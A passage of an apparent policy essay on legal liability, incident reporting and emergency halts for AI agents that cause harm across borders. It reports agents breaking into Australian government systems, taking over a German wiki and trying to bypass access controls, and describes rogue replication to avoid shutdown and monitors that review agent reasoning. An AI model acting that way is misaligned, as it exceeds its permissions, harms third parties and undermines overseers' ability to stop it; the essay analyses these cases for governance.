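Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product, often even if it was not careless. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face the same standard as other manufacturers. American courts have started to consider whether product liability applies to AI. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's survey of the field, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

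The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it and, as Blycha and colleagues note, its ability to keep learning after its sale.

Several of the directive's rules deal directly with the difficulties of suing over an agent:

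- A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against its importer or authorised representative inside the EU.
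- A manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, for injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they didn't use professionally. A cyclist could claim if an agent's mistake led to faulty brakes, but neither the Japanese manufacturer nor any other company could claim for the deleted bookings. The directive would also be little use against an agent that escapes from a developer's test, because the developer has not yet put it on the market. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025.

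The bicycle maker might have a related claim against its own supplier. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that customers may accuse vendors of failing to warn them that an agent could enter other companies' systems. Such a claim could help the bicycle maker recover some of what it has to pay, but the manufacturer would first have to win its own case.

### Computer misuse and the problem of intent

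Laws against hacking seem the closest match, since an agent entered the manufacturer's system without permission. Dickinson Wright notes that the CFAA, the federal hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation and lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue. The intent requirement is a difficulty here because the bicycle maker intended to buy brakes and did not know that its agent was in the production system.

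American law generally treats a computer program as the tool of whoever uses it. This helps someone suing the bicycle maker for negligence, because the company can't blame its agent. But it makes a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) harder, because the agent has no intention of its own that a court could attribute to the company. The CFAA also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, which protects developers in particular.

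A lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far hacking laws reach. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued under California's computer-access law over the conduct of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI is contesting the case.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want Congress to change the federal law. They introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers both developers and operators (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would face civil and criminal liability for failing to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

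The bill's provision for developers would largely solve the problem of intent, because "had reason to know" is close to a negligence standard. It is controversial for the same reason, since people could go to prison for something near carelessness. The provision for operators is harder to interpret. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley speaks of users who deploy an agent recklessly, whereas the later description applies "recklessly" to what the agent does. A court can judge whether a company was reckless much more easily than whether a program was.

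As of December 2026, the AI Agent Accountability Act has not become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal on 18 November, alongside a similar House bill, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress and may get some Republican support, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

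An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and proposes judging an agent's conduct as if it were a person's, then holding whoever runs the model liable. OpenAI would be liable for the July attack as though it had hacked Hugging Face itself. Google would be liable for the actions of the Chinese model Kimi if it ran Kimi on its own hardware, and so would a private individual who ran DeepSeek for that model's actions. This approach has the great advantage of naming one liable party in advance. However, the speakers at Keith's panel warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law, and a private individual may be unable to pay for the damage.

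### Contracts that move the risk

A contract claim is often simpler because the claimant usually needs to prove only that the other side broke its promise. If the marketplace's terms forbid participants to enter each other's systems, the manufacturer may not have to show intent or carelessness. According to Dickinson Wright, a deal made by software can bind a company in nearly every American state, even if no person reviewed it. But the customers who lost their bookings can't bring a contract claim against the bicycle maker because they have no contract with it.

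Contracts also determine whether a developer or its customer bears a loss. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. TecnoAndroid compared guidance from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and two industry groups, and found no agreement on who should answer for an agent's behaviour. Microsoft's version leaves the customer responsible for the agent's actions in every type of cloud service.

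The manufacturer never accepted the developer's terms, so those terms can't stop the manufacturer from suing the developer. But if the terms also include an indemnity, the bicycle maker has to repay the developer whatever it loses in court. A small company can rarely negotiate the indemnity away.

Customers have some recourse against providers. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to buy ten chairs at $100 each but instead buys one chair 1,000 times, turning a $1,000 order into a $100,000 one. The customer could argue that the provider was grossly negligent, which might let the customer recover more than the contract's cap on damages.

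### When either of two firms could prevent the harm

How the law divides a loss affects whether anyone prevents it. Suppose the 80,000 euros of damage is certain unless someone acts. The developer could prevent it with further training, or the bicycle maker could prevent it by checking every password its agent uses. Either measure costs 50,000 euros, which is less than the damage, so prevention is worthwhile.

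In an example with two firms, the damage would be 80 and preventing it would cost one firm 50. If each firm expects to pay half the damage, neither acts, because 40 is less than 50. If both know that one firm will bear the whole loss, that firm acts. Its share only has to exceed 62.5%, which is 50 divided by 80.

Uncertainty about who will pay can have the same effect as sharing liability. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the court will make the other pay everything, each expects to lose 40 and does nothing. A clear rule may therefore prevent more harm than having a court carefully assess afterwards how much each firm contributed.

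The two firms could also solve this by agreeing to split the cost of the password check, so that each pays 25 instead of 40. This is realistic when they already have a contract and foresee the problem, but much less so for companies whose agents meet by chance.

Which firm bears the loss also matters. Suppose the check would cost the bicycle maker 100 instead of 50, while the developer could still prevent the harm for 50. If the developer's terms move the entire loss to the bicycle maker, the bicycle maker would rather bear the loss of 80 than spend 100 on the check. The developer expects to pay nothing, so it doesn't act either.

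Even a clear rule that puts everything on one firm can fail for three reasons.

*Insolvency.* Suppose the expected harm is still 80, but it comes from a one-in-ten chance of losing 800. The liable firm has only 200, so its expected loss is 20. It can afford to spend 50 on prevention, but that is more than it expects to lose, so it does nothing. If the harm occurs, the victim gets at most 200 of its 800.

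Making a second, solvent firm liable for the remaining 600 would help, because that firm would spend 50 on the precaution to avoid an expected loss of 60. Compulsory insurance could also work if the insurer charged less to firms that took the precaution. Keith's panel discussed a scheme modelled on the one for American nuclear power, but experts noted that insurers would find AI risks hard to price, partly because different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

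Existing insurance does more to compensate victims than to prevent harm. According to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a victim's cyber policy typically covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The policy held by the company that ran the agent won't automatically cover attacks on others. If the manufacturer's insurer pays and doesn't try to recover the money from anyone, neither the developer nor the bicycle maker has a reason to spend 50 on prevention.

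*Missing evidence and foreign defendants.* These reduce the chance that the firm will actually have to pay:

| Obstacle | Expected payment | Does the firm spend 50? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | Yes |
| The victim can prove its case four times in five | 64 | Yes |
| The victim can collect abroad three times in four | 60 | Yes |
| Both | 48 | No |

In this example, each obstacle is harmless on its own, but together they remove the reason to act. Missing evidence is a particular problem because the defendant often controls the logs. A firm that can reduce its expected payment by recording less has a reason to do so, unless a court treats a missing record as evidence against it, which is roughly the effect of the disclosure rule in the EU directive.

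### Rules, courts and bailiffs in different countries

A country needs three separate legal powers to make a foreign company pay. In the case of the deleted bookings, they work as follows.

More than one country can make rules covering the same act by an AI agent. Suppose an agent built by an American developer and run by a German company breaks into computers in Japan. Japan can prohibit people abroad from doing this because the harm happens there. Germany can regulate it because a German company ran the agent, and the United States can impose duties on the developer.

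Japanese courts can generally hear a claim over harm that occurs in Japan, unless someone acting abroad could not ordinarily have foreseen harm there. The manufacturer can easily show that harm in Japan was foreseeable, since the agent was negotiating with it. If the agent had instead followed a link to an unknown company's server that happened to be in Osaka, the bicycle maker would have a better argument that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit in Japan.

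A Japanese court can seize assets in Japan, but it can't take money from the bicycle maker's bank account in Germany. To enforce the judgment there, the manufacturer would have to ask a German court to recognise it. That court would check, among other things, whether the bicycle maker received proper notice of the case and whether Japan would recognise a similar German judgment. It would not normally hear the whole case again.

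The manufacturer could avoid that step by suing in Germany from the start, though it would have to bring its evidence there. It could also sue the developer in California, where the developer has its money and AB 316 might apply.

Courts can't always compensate for weak enforcement by awarding higher damages. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian award against a Japanese company, because punitive damages conflicted with Japanese public policy. If a court raises damages to make up for victims who never sue, courts in other countries may refuse to enforce the increase.

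Companies that trade regularly already avoid much of this. Germany, Japan and Singapore have all joined a United Nations convention on international sales, so one set of rules covers the brake order itself unless the parties opt out. All three have also joined the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce the decisions of private arbitrators. If the marketplace's terms require arbitration in Singapore, the manufacturer can probably collect in Germany more easily with an arbitrator's decision than with a court judgment. This helps only those who accepted the terms, so the customers who lost their bookings, or a company whose server the agent entered by chance, would still have to go to court.

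### When two laws conflict

An agent that obeys the law would prevent many of these disputes, but it is unclear what obeying the law means for a program. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that courts generally judge the conduct of people and organisations that have legal status, which AI systems lack. It proposes giving agents legal duties without legal rights. A simpler test would be whether the act would be illegal if an employee did it. Neither approach settles which country's law the agent should follow.

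Obeying the strictest law can work when one country permits what another forbids. But it effectively gives every country a veto and can harm people the rule was never meant to affect. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports.

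When one authority requires what another forbids, there is no strictest law for an agent to follow. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, and EU law prohibits European companies from complying with them. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company does much of its business in America, ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the prohibition could apply even if no American authority had ordered the company to end them. But the German court also had to consider whether upholding the contracts would cost the company too much. An agent could not have looked up the answer in advance, because it depended on how judges would weigh the prohibition against the company's losses.

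Suppose the dispute over the deleted bookings leads to the two incompatible orders described earlier, a Japanese one to keep the agents' messages and a German one to delete them. The records agent should do roughly the following:

1. Check whether it can satisfy both orders. EU data protection law allows companies to keep personal data that they need for a legal claim, so the German authority might accept a locked copy.
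2. Avoid the irreversible option in the meantime. The company can delete the messages next week, but it can't recover them after deleting them today.
3. Restrict access to the messages and tell the company's lawyers about both orders and their deadlines.
4. Wait for a person with the authority to decide, who can ask the court or the data protection authority to change its order.

This is a sensible default, but if the deletion deadline passes at midnight while the agent waits, the bicycle maker would have broken a German order. The company should therefore decide beforehand who answers such questions outside office hours. The agent should not choose which law to break, partly because the company and its directors would face the penalty.

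### Whether existing law is enough

Some lawyers think courts already have most of what they need to assign liability, because the defendant is always a person or a company. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told Keith's panel. A Canadian tribunal took this approach in 2024 when it held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

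DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, partly agrees. He argues that a lawsuit can't deter an agent directly, because it has no career or savings to lose, but that liability can make a company more careful about what its agents may do. He adds that this has to lead to actual controls before the agent acts, since otherwise liability matters only after the damage is done.

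By contrast, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps, especially for the developers of AI models. Blycha and colleagues point to a "legal attribution gap", where technical systems can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Keith's panel was most doubtful about cases where several parties had modified an open model or nobody intended the harm.

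The two sides disagree more about facts than about legal principles, and evidence could settle some of the factual questions. One is how often victims can find out who harmed them. If Hugging Face's experience is typical, a capable victim can find out with the other party's help. If Services Australia's is typical, many victims won't know that anything happened until a developer tells them, and no liability rule could help them before then.

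It is also unclear whether courts will hold developers liable to third parties for inadequate safeguards. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the state wins under existing law, the case for new legislation on developers will be weaker. If the court dismisses the claims because OpenAI owed no such duty or lacked the necessary intent, the Hawley and Murphy bill would address a gap in existing law.

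Even a clear win for California would not settle whether a developer has to pay for harm done by an agent that another company runs. OpenAI both trained the models and ran the agents in the 2026 incidents, so there was only one company to sue. In the case of the deleted bookings, a German company ran the agent on a model that someone else had trained, perhaps under terms that made the customer solely responsible. The developer's liability is much less certain when the roles are split this way, and this will become the more common arrangement as companies send more agents into each other's systems.

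## Warning other organisations and stopping agents across borders

A damages claim comes after the harm. While an agent is still running, or a flaw it found is still open, someone may need to take three separate steps: report to a regulator, warn the organisations at risk, and stop the agent. Reporting lets the regulator investigate and compare cases, warning lets the owners of exposed systems fix them, and stopping the agent limits the damage even if nobody yet understands the cause.

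A company can warn another organisation, report to a regulator or stop its agents without doing the others. In July 2026 OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its software store and resumed its security tests the next day. A developer could also send a full report to a regulator in California without telling the owner of an affected server in Canberra.

### Why developers prepare for prevention more than response

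Mengesha's argument that frontier safety policies neglect joint response appeared in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026, according to Mengesha's publication record. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems the next day.

The evidence comes from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all set clear internal triggers, such as OpenAI's capability thresholds, and name who decides. But the triggers treat each kind of danger separately, and the response stays inside the company. Mengesha finds no agreed response to a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, or to a model that copies itself out of its developer's control and then does nothing obviously dangerous. In such a crisis, developers, cloud companies and governments might be discussing what to do for the first time.

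This conclusion is based on only a few policies, but the Medicare case supports it. OpenAI had detailed capability thresholds, yet it reported a break-in at a government agency to a public inbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Sam Altman admitted the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

The explanation is largely that the developer pays for warnings while other organisations get most of the benefit. Suppose a team that can warn outsiders within a day costs a developer 2 million euros a year. It saves 100 other organisations 50,000 euros each, or 5 million in total, but the developer gains only 500,000 from a better reputation. The developer therefore has no commercial reason to fund the team, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost.

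Mengesha adds that companies like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits what they can do later and weakens their position with regulators and competitors. A trigger that goes off too easily also damages their credibility. Uncertainty makes these problems worse. In climate cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, groups could avoid a shared disaster if they contributed enough, but cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know how much was enough.

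### What other dangerous fields do

Mengesha takes a different device from each of three fields:

- *Nuclear safety* has a common scale for incidents, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintains. People in different countries can understand how serious an event is without negotiating the terms during a crisis.
- *Pandemic preparedness* has deadlines. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency.
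- *Critical infrastructure* in the United States has a lead agency for each sector, which brings owners and operators together through standing channels.

Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low in impact, which was reasonable for the data involved. But the breach was much more serious as a sign that an unreleased model would break into a government system to finish a research task. A common scale that rated the damage and the agent's behaviour separately could have brought in the AI Safety Institute sooner.

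Countries often agree on such arrangements only after a disaster. Workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion in April 1986, before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. By September, governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, finds that governance after a crisis works best when it can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It notes that after Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency already offered governments a place to negotiate.

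AI incidents are in some ways harder to deal with than nuclear accidents. A nuclear accident is easy to recognise, while an agent's misconduct may look like a software bug, a cyberattack or an ordinary visit to a website. There may also be less time to respond, and nobody wants to learn through a series of serious accidents.

Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work roughly as follows:

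1. An independent panel chooses scenarios, such as a developer's test agent entering a foreign government's system.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and public agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. The participants rehearse the scenarios together and revise their plans after drills and real incidents.

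If OpenAI had planned to email a public address and Services Australia had planned to check that address once a day, a reviewer could have seen in advance that a warning might go unread for up to a day. The registry could also require companies to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

A company can file an impressive plan that it can't or won't carry out. Mengesha acknowledges this weakness, and also warns that filed plans could create false confidence and that industry might influence which scenarios the panel chooses. Drills seem the most valuable part because they are hard to fake. The registry could start in one country or among a few developers, as long as its procedures were compatible with those elsewhere.

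### Whether OpenAI's new reporting policy closes the gap

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out a policy that addresses part of Mengesha's criticism. Any employee can flag a possible incident. Safety staff then assess what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it.

According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the complex category is particularly for cases involving third parties and would have included the Hugging Face attack. The incidents that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline, although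 OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. Counting from then, a deadline of six business days would have fallen on 20 August and one of 12 business days on 28 August, both well before the email of 10 September. But these deadlines are for telling the public, and the owner of a vulnerable system needs to know before the public does.

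The policy also lets OpenAI decide what counts as reportable. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 but did not disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. CNA also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, including an intrusion into the RubyGems registry. That acknowledgement makes it considerably more likely that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the junk packages there in May, though CNA calls the intrusion recent, so it may have been a separate incident.

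Other developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed similar incidents months afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry has no common disclosure standard and wants to develop one with other developers and regulators. The Straits Times reports that Jason Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

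Mengesha's claim therefore holds up fairly well. OpenAI has improved how it informs others, but its policy doesn't commit anyone to a joint response, and a company can change a voluntary policy at any time.

### The reporting rules

Several laws already require reports about AI or cybersecurity incidents:

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
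| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the European Commission's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | A serious incident, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for these models | Developers that have signed it, to the same authorities | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for cybersecurity breaches | August 2025 |
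| EU NIS2 Directive | Organisations in important sectors, to a national authority or response team | An incident that significantly affects their services | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | October 2024, through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A flaw in their product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | 11 September 2026 |
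| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the state's financial regulator | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Australia's data breach scheme | Organisations holding personal information, to the information commissioner and the people affected | A breach likely to cause someone serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion | February 2018 |

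SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers injuries and deaths from a loss of control or from stolen model files, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's final law is largely similar but has a shorter reporting deadline.

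### Applying the rules to the Medicare breach

The time limit for a developer's duty would have started by 12 August, because OpenAI had recorded the breach by then, but the limit for a victim's duty would have started on 11 September at the earliest, when staff at Services Australia read the email.

| Rule | Would it have applied? | Deadline if it had | Would OpenAI have had to tell Australia? |
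| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act and code of practice | Probably not, since the model was experimental and not on the market | 17 August under the code's five-day limit | No |
| NIS2 | No, since Services Australia is outside the EU | 12 September for the victim's first warning | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, since OpenAI did not make the portal | 24 hours after the maker learned of the flaw | No |
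| SB 53 | Probably not, since nobody was hurt and the catastrophic risk was not apparent | 27 August | No |
| RAISE Act | No, since it had not taken effect | 15 August | No |
| Australian data breach scheme | Probably not, since the agent apparently reached no personal information | About 11 October to finish assessing a suspicion | No, the duty would have been on Services Australia |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the flaw. According to Information Age, the agency told its minister in a briefing that the breach had no regulatory implications, and the agency was apparently right.

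The answer under the AI Act is the least certain. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but regulators could dispute whether this exclusion covers an experimental model closely related to one already on sale. Even if the Act applied, the report would have gone to Brussels. SB 53 lets California share reports with the federal government but does not require anyone to warn a foreign agency.

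Some definitions are also based on the assumption that the attacker is human. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of a product must report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. An agent that breaks in to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria isn't obviously malicious, so the maker may not have to report the flaw, even though others could exploit it too.

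The American state laws may not last either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a proposed federal framework could displace them before the federal rules were ready.

### What a duty to warn would need

OpenAI's account of four Australian cases shows how much depends on the trigger. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, summarises them:

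- At Services Australia, the model ran commands and took internal files.
- At a Victorian health agency, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. OpenAI couldn't tell how much of this the agency had meant to be accessible.
- At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the model used a public tool that supplied its own credentials, and received internal logs and settings.
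- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. The material they did download appears to have been public.

A rule that applies only to injury or very large losses would cover none of these cases. One that covers unauthorised access would clearly include Services Australia and might include the Victorian and New South Wales agencies. A rule that covers attempts would also include the institute.

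Unauthorised access, including doubtful cases, seems the best trigger for a private warning. The Victorian agency knows what it meant to publish, so it can resolve the doubt more easily than OpenAI can. Reports to a regulator could have a higher threshold, since a regulator can't usefully investigate every blocked login.

The first warning should also be short and easy to correct. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. On 28 September, it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Unless the two statements used "credentials" differently, the agency went more than two weeks without a fact it needed to decide which passwords and keys to replace.

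If developers had been required to warn the system's owner and the national cyber agency within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect unauthorised access, OpenAI's deadline would have been 15 August, 26 days before its actual email. If Services Australia had then reacted as quickly as it did in September, the flawed portal would have gone offline around 20 August instead of 15 September.

That would have been an improvement, but it doesn't address the 54 days in which OpenAI might not have noticed the breach. A duty to warn needs to come with a duty to monitor, because otherwise a developer that monitors less closely has less to report. Australia could include both duties in the AI safety legislation its government plans for 2027.

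### Who can order a stop

The deployer can usually act fastest. The bicycle maker can shut down its purchasing agent and withdraw its credentials within minutes.

Shutting down one agent may not be enough if it has started others. Reid and colleagues describe a danger they call rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and avoids shutdown. The company that deployed the original may believe it has stopped every copy when some are still running. Limits on spending and on the number of copies can contain this, but they have to be in place before the copying starts.

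A developer can also cut off an agent if it hosts the model the agent uses, but not if the agent runs on a downloaded copy. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* guide describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if it finds a potential problem. The agent keeps working during the review, so it may have deleted a file or sent a message before the system stops it. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and advises customers to require human approval for consequential actions.

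Developers can stop their own training. thezvi quotes a report that OpenAI paused training of Astra for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI made that decision itself and could decide when to resume.

A platform can suspend an agent's account, and a software registry can remove a malicious package or block new uploads. Neither can act on other platforms, and removing a package doesn't delete copies that programmers have already installed.

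The European Commission has much broader power over general-purpose models on the EU market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission would normally gather evidence and hear the developer first, so it could deal with a dangerous model over weeks or months, but would be far too slow to stop an agent that is attacking a server now. This power would probably not have applied to OpenAI's experimental model.

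SB 53 gives California no comparable power to withdraw a model. Australia had little practical way to stop an agent running on OpenAI's computers in the United States, so Services Australia protected itself by taking its portal offline. This worked, but researchers also lost access to the public statistics.

### Market circuit breakers and emergency response teams

Financial markets can halt many companies' trading at once. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, every American stock exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% can cause another pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Nobody has to decide during a panic whether the fall is serious enough, and traders can't avoid the halt by moving to another exchange.

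Agent marketplaces have no common rule of this kind. Suppose a false report of a brake shortage leads many companies' agents to place excessive orders on three marketplaces. If the Singapore marketplace alone halts, the agents may send all their orders to the other two and worsen the surge there.

Computer emergency response teams collect reports of attacks, find out whom else an attack may affect, and help those organisations respond. The first team began in the United States after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers in November 1988. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so they could not receive emails explaining the remedy. Many countries now have a national team, and teams have worked together through an international forum since 1990.

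These teams could already handle part of the problem with AI agents. Australia's response team, the Australian Cyber Security Centre within the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), was an obvious place for OpenAI to send its warning in August. The centre learned of the breach from Services Australia on 15 September, and ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian staff the next day. But a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was only scheduled for 22 September. OpenAI had no duty to contact the centre and had apparently not arranged in advance how its own experts would talk to it.

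A team of this kind can warn and advise, but it usually can't order companies to halt their agents. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has combined warning and halting across agent platforms. Several platforms would have to halt agents at the same time, and several registries would have to undo harmful changes together. The platform and registry operators would also need somewhere to meet and legal protection for acting jointly, but no standards body has brought them together to arrange this.

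Governments have also begun to set up direct contacts. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, which could help if each suspected the other of an attack that an agent had carried out on its own. The announcement does not oblige either government to report incidents, and a government can only pass on what it knows. Washington could not have used the channel to pass on information about an incident that a company had kept to itself.

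### Monitoring across many organisations

Some attacks are hard for any one organisation to notice. Suppose an agent tries three stolen passwords at each of 40 suppliers. Each supplier investigates only after ten failed logins, so none of them notices. If they shared their counts, they would see 120 failed attempts from the same source.

Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. Where companies share a marketplace, its operator can combine data from all of them and look for unusual patterns. Counts of failed logins or cancelled orders may be enough for this, without the companies revealing their agents' full conversations. The framework can also require participants to report incidents to each other and agree beforehand how to respond to a data leak.

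Agents on the open internet interact without an operator between them. Organisations could volunteer to pool their data, or researchers could estimate the whole pattern of interactions from the part they can see. Reid and colleagues think these methods are at an early stage, and it isn't settled who would run them. The organisations that volunteer may be the careful ones, so their data could miss the places where agents cause the most trouble.

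### The costs of warnings and halts

A good monitor can still produce mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose a developer checks a million agent sessions a day, and ten of them involve unauthorised access. Its monitor catches nine of these but also flags one harmless session in a thousand. That produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If the developer passed on every alert, recipients would soon ignore them.

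Recipients also have to work out whether a warning is genuine. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said that the agency's public inbox tended to attract hoaxes. A developer can reduce both problems by having staff check an alert quickly and then sending the warning to a contact it has verified in advance. It should not wait for certainty, as OpenAI did when it spent 29 days validating the facts.

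A warning can also reveal a weakness to attackers if it spreads too soon. The Medicare portal stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI's email, and publishing details of the flaw in that time could have led someone else to exploit it. Security researchers usually tell the owner privately and publish later, often after 90 days or once a repair is available. Developers could do the same when their agents break into systems, as long as the publication date is fixed. If the owner can delay publication indefinitely, other organisations with the same flaw may never hear of it.

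Halts can harm people who did nothing wrong. The American order barring foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models ended up cutting off everyone. A badly designed halt can also cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two days. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling.

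The operator's liability affects when it will act. Suppose halting a marketplace for an hour costs its users 200,000 euros, and a suspected attack, if real, would cause 2 million euros of damage. A halt is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 10%. But if the marketplace has to compensate users for the halt and would bear only 250,000 euros of the damage from an attack, it will wait until the chance is above 80%. Protecting operators from claims over halts made in good faith would bring these thresholds closer together.

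A company could also use that protection to shut out a competitor. Competition law in the United States and the EU restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to block a company's agents might count as a boycott. Sharing technical evidence carries much less legal risk. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. An agreement among developers to delay their products would be riskier, even if safety were the reason.

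Marketplaces could share evidence that a freight company's agent is stealing passwords and then each decide whether to suspend it. This is legally cautious but slow, and the agent can keep working on marketplaces that haven't yet decided. For emergencies, a suspension rule that a public authority has approved in advance would be better, with a measurable trigger, a short time limit and a quick way for the freight company to challenge the suspension.

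## How model-level and institutional measures fit together

A suspension rule can shut a freight company's agent out of every marketplace at once, but it works much better if the agent accepts the suspension than if it opens new accounts under another name. Which of these the agent does depends largely on how the developer trained the model.

Two measures are complements if each makes the other more useful, and substitutes if each makes the other less necessary. This rule and this training are complements.

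### Complements and substitutes

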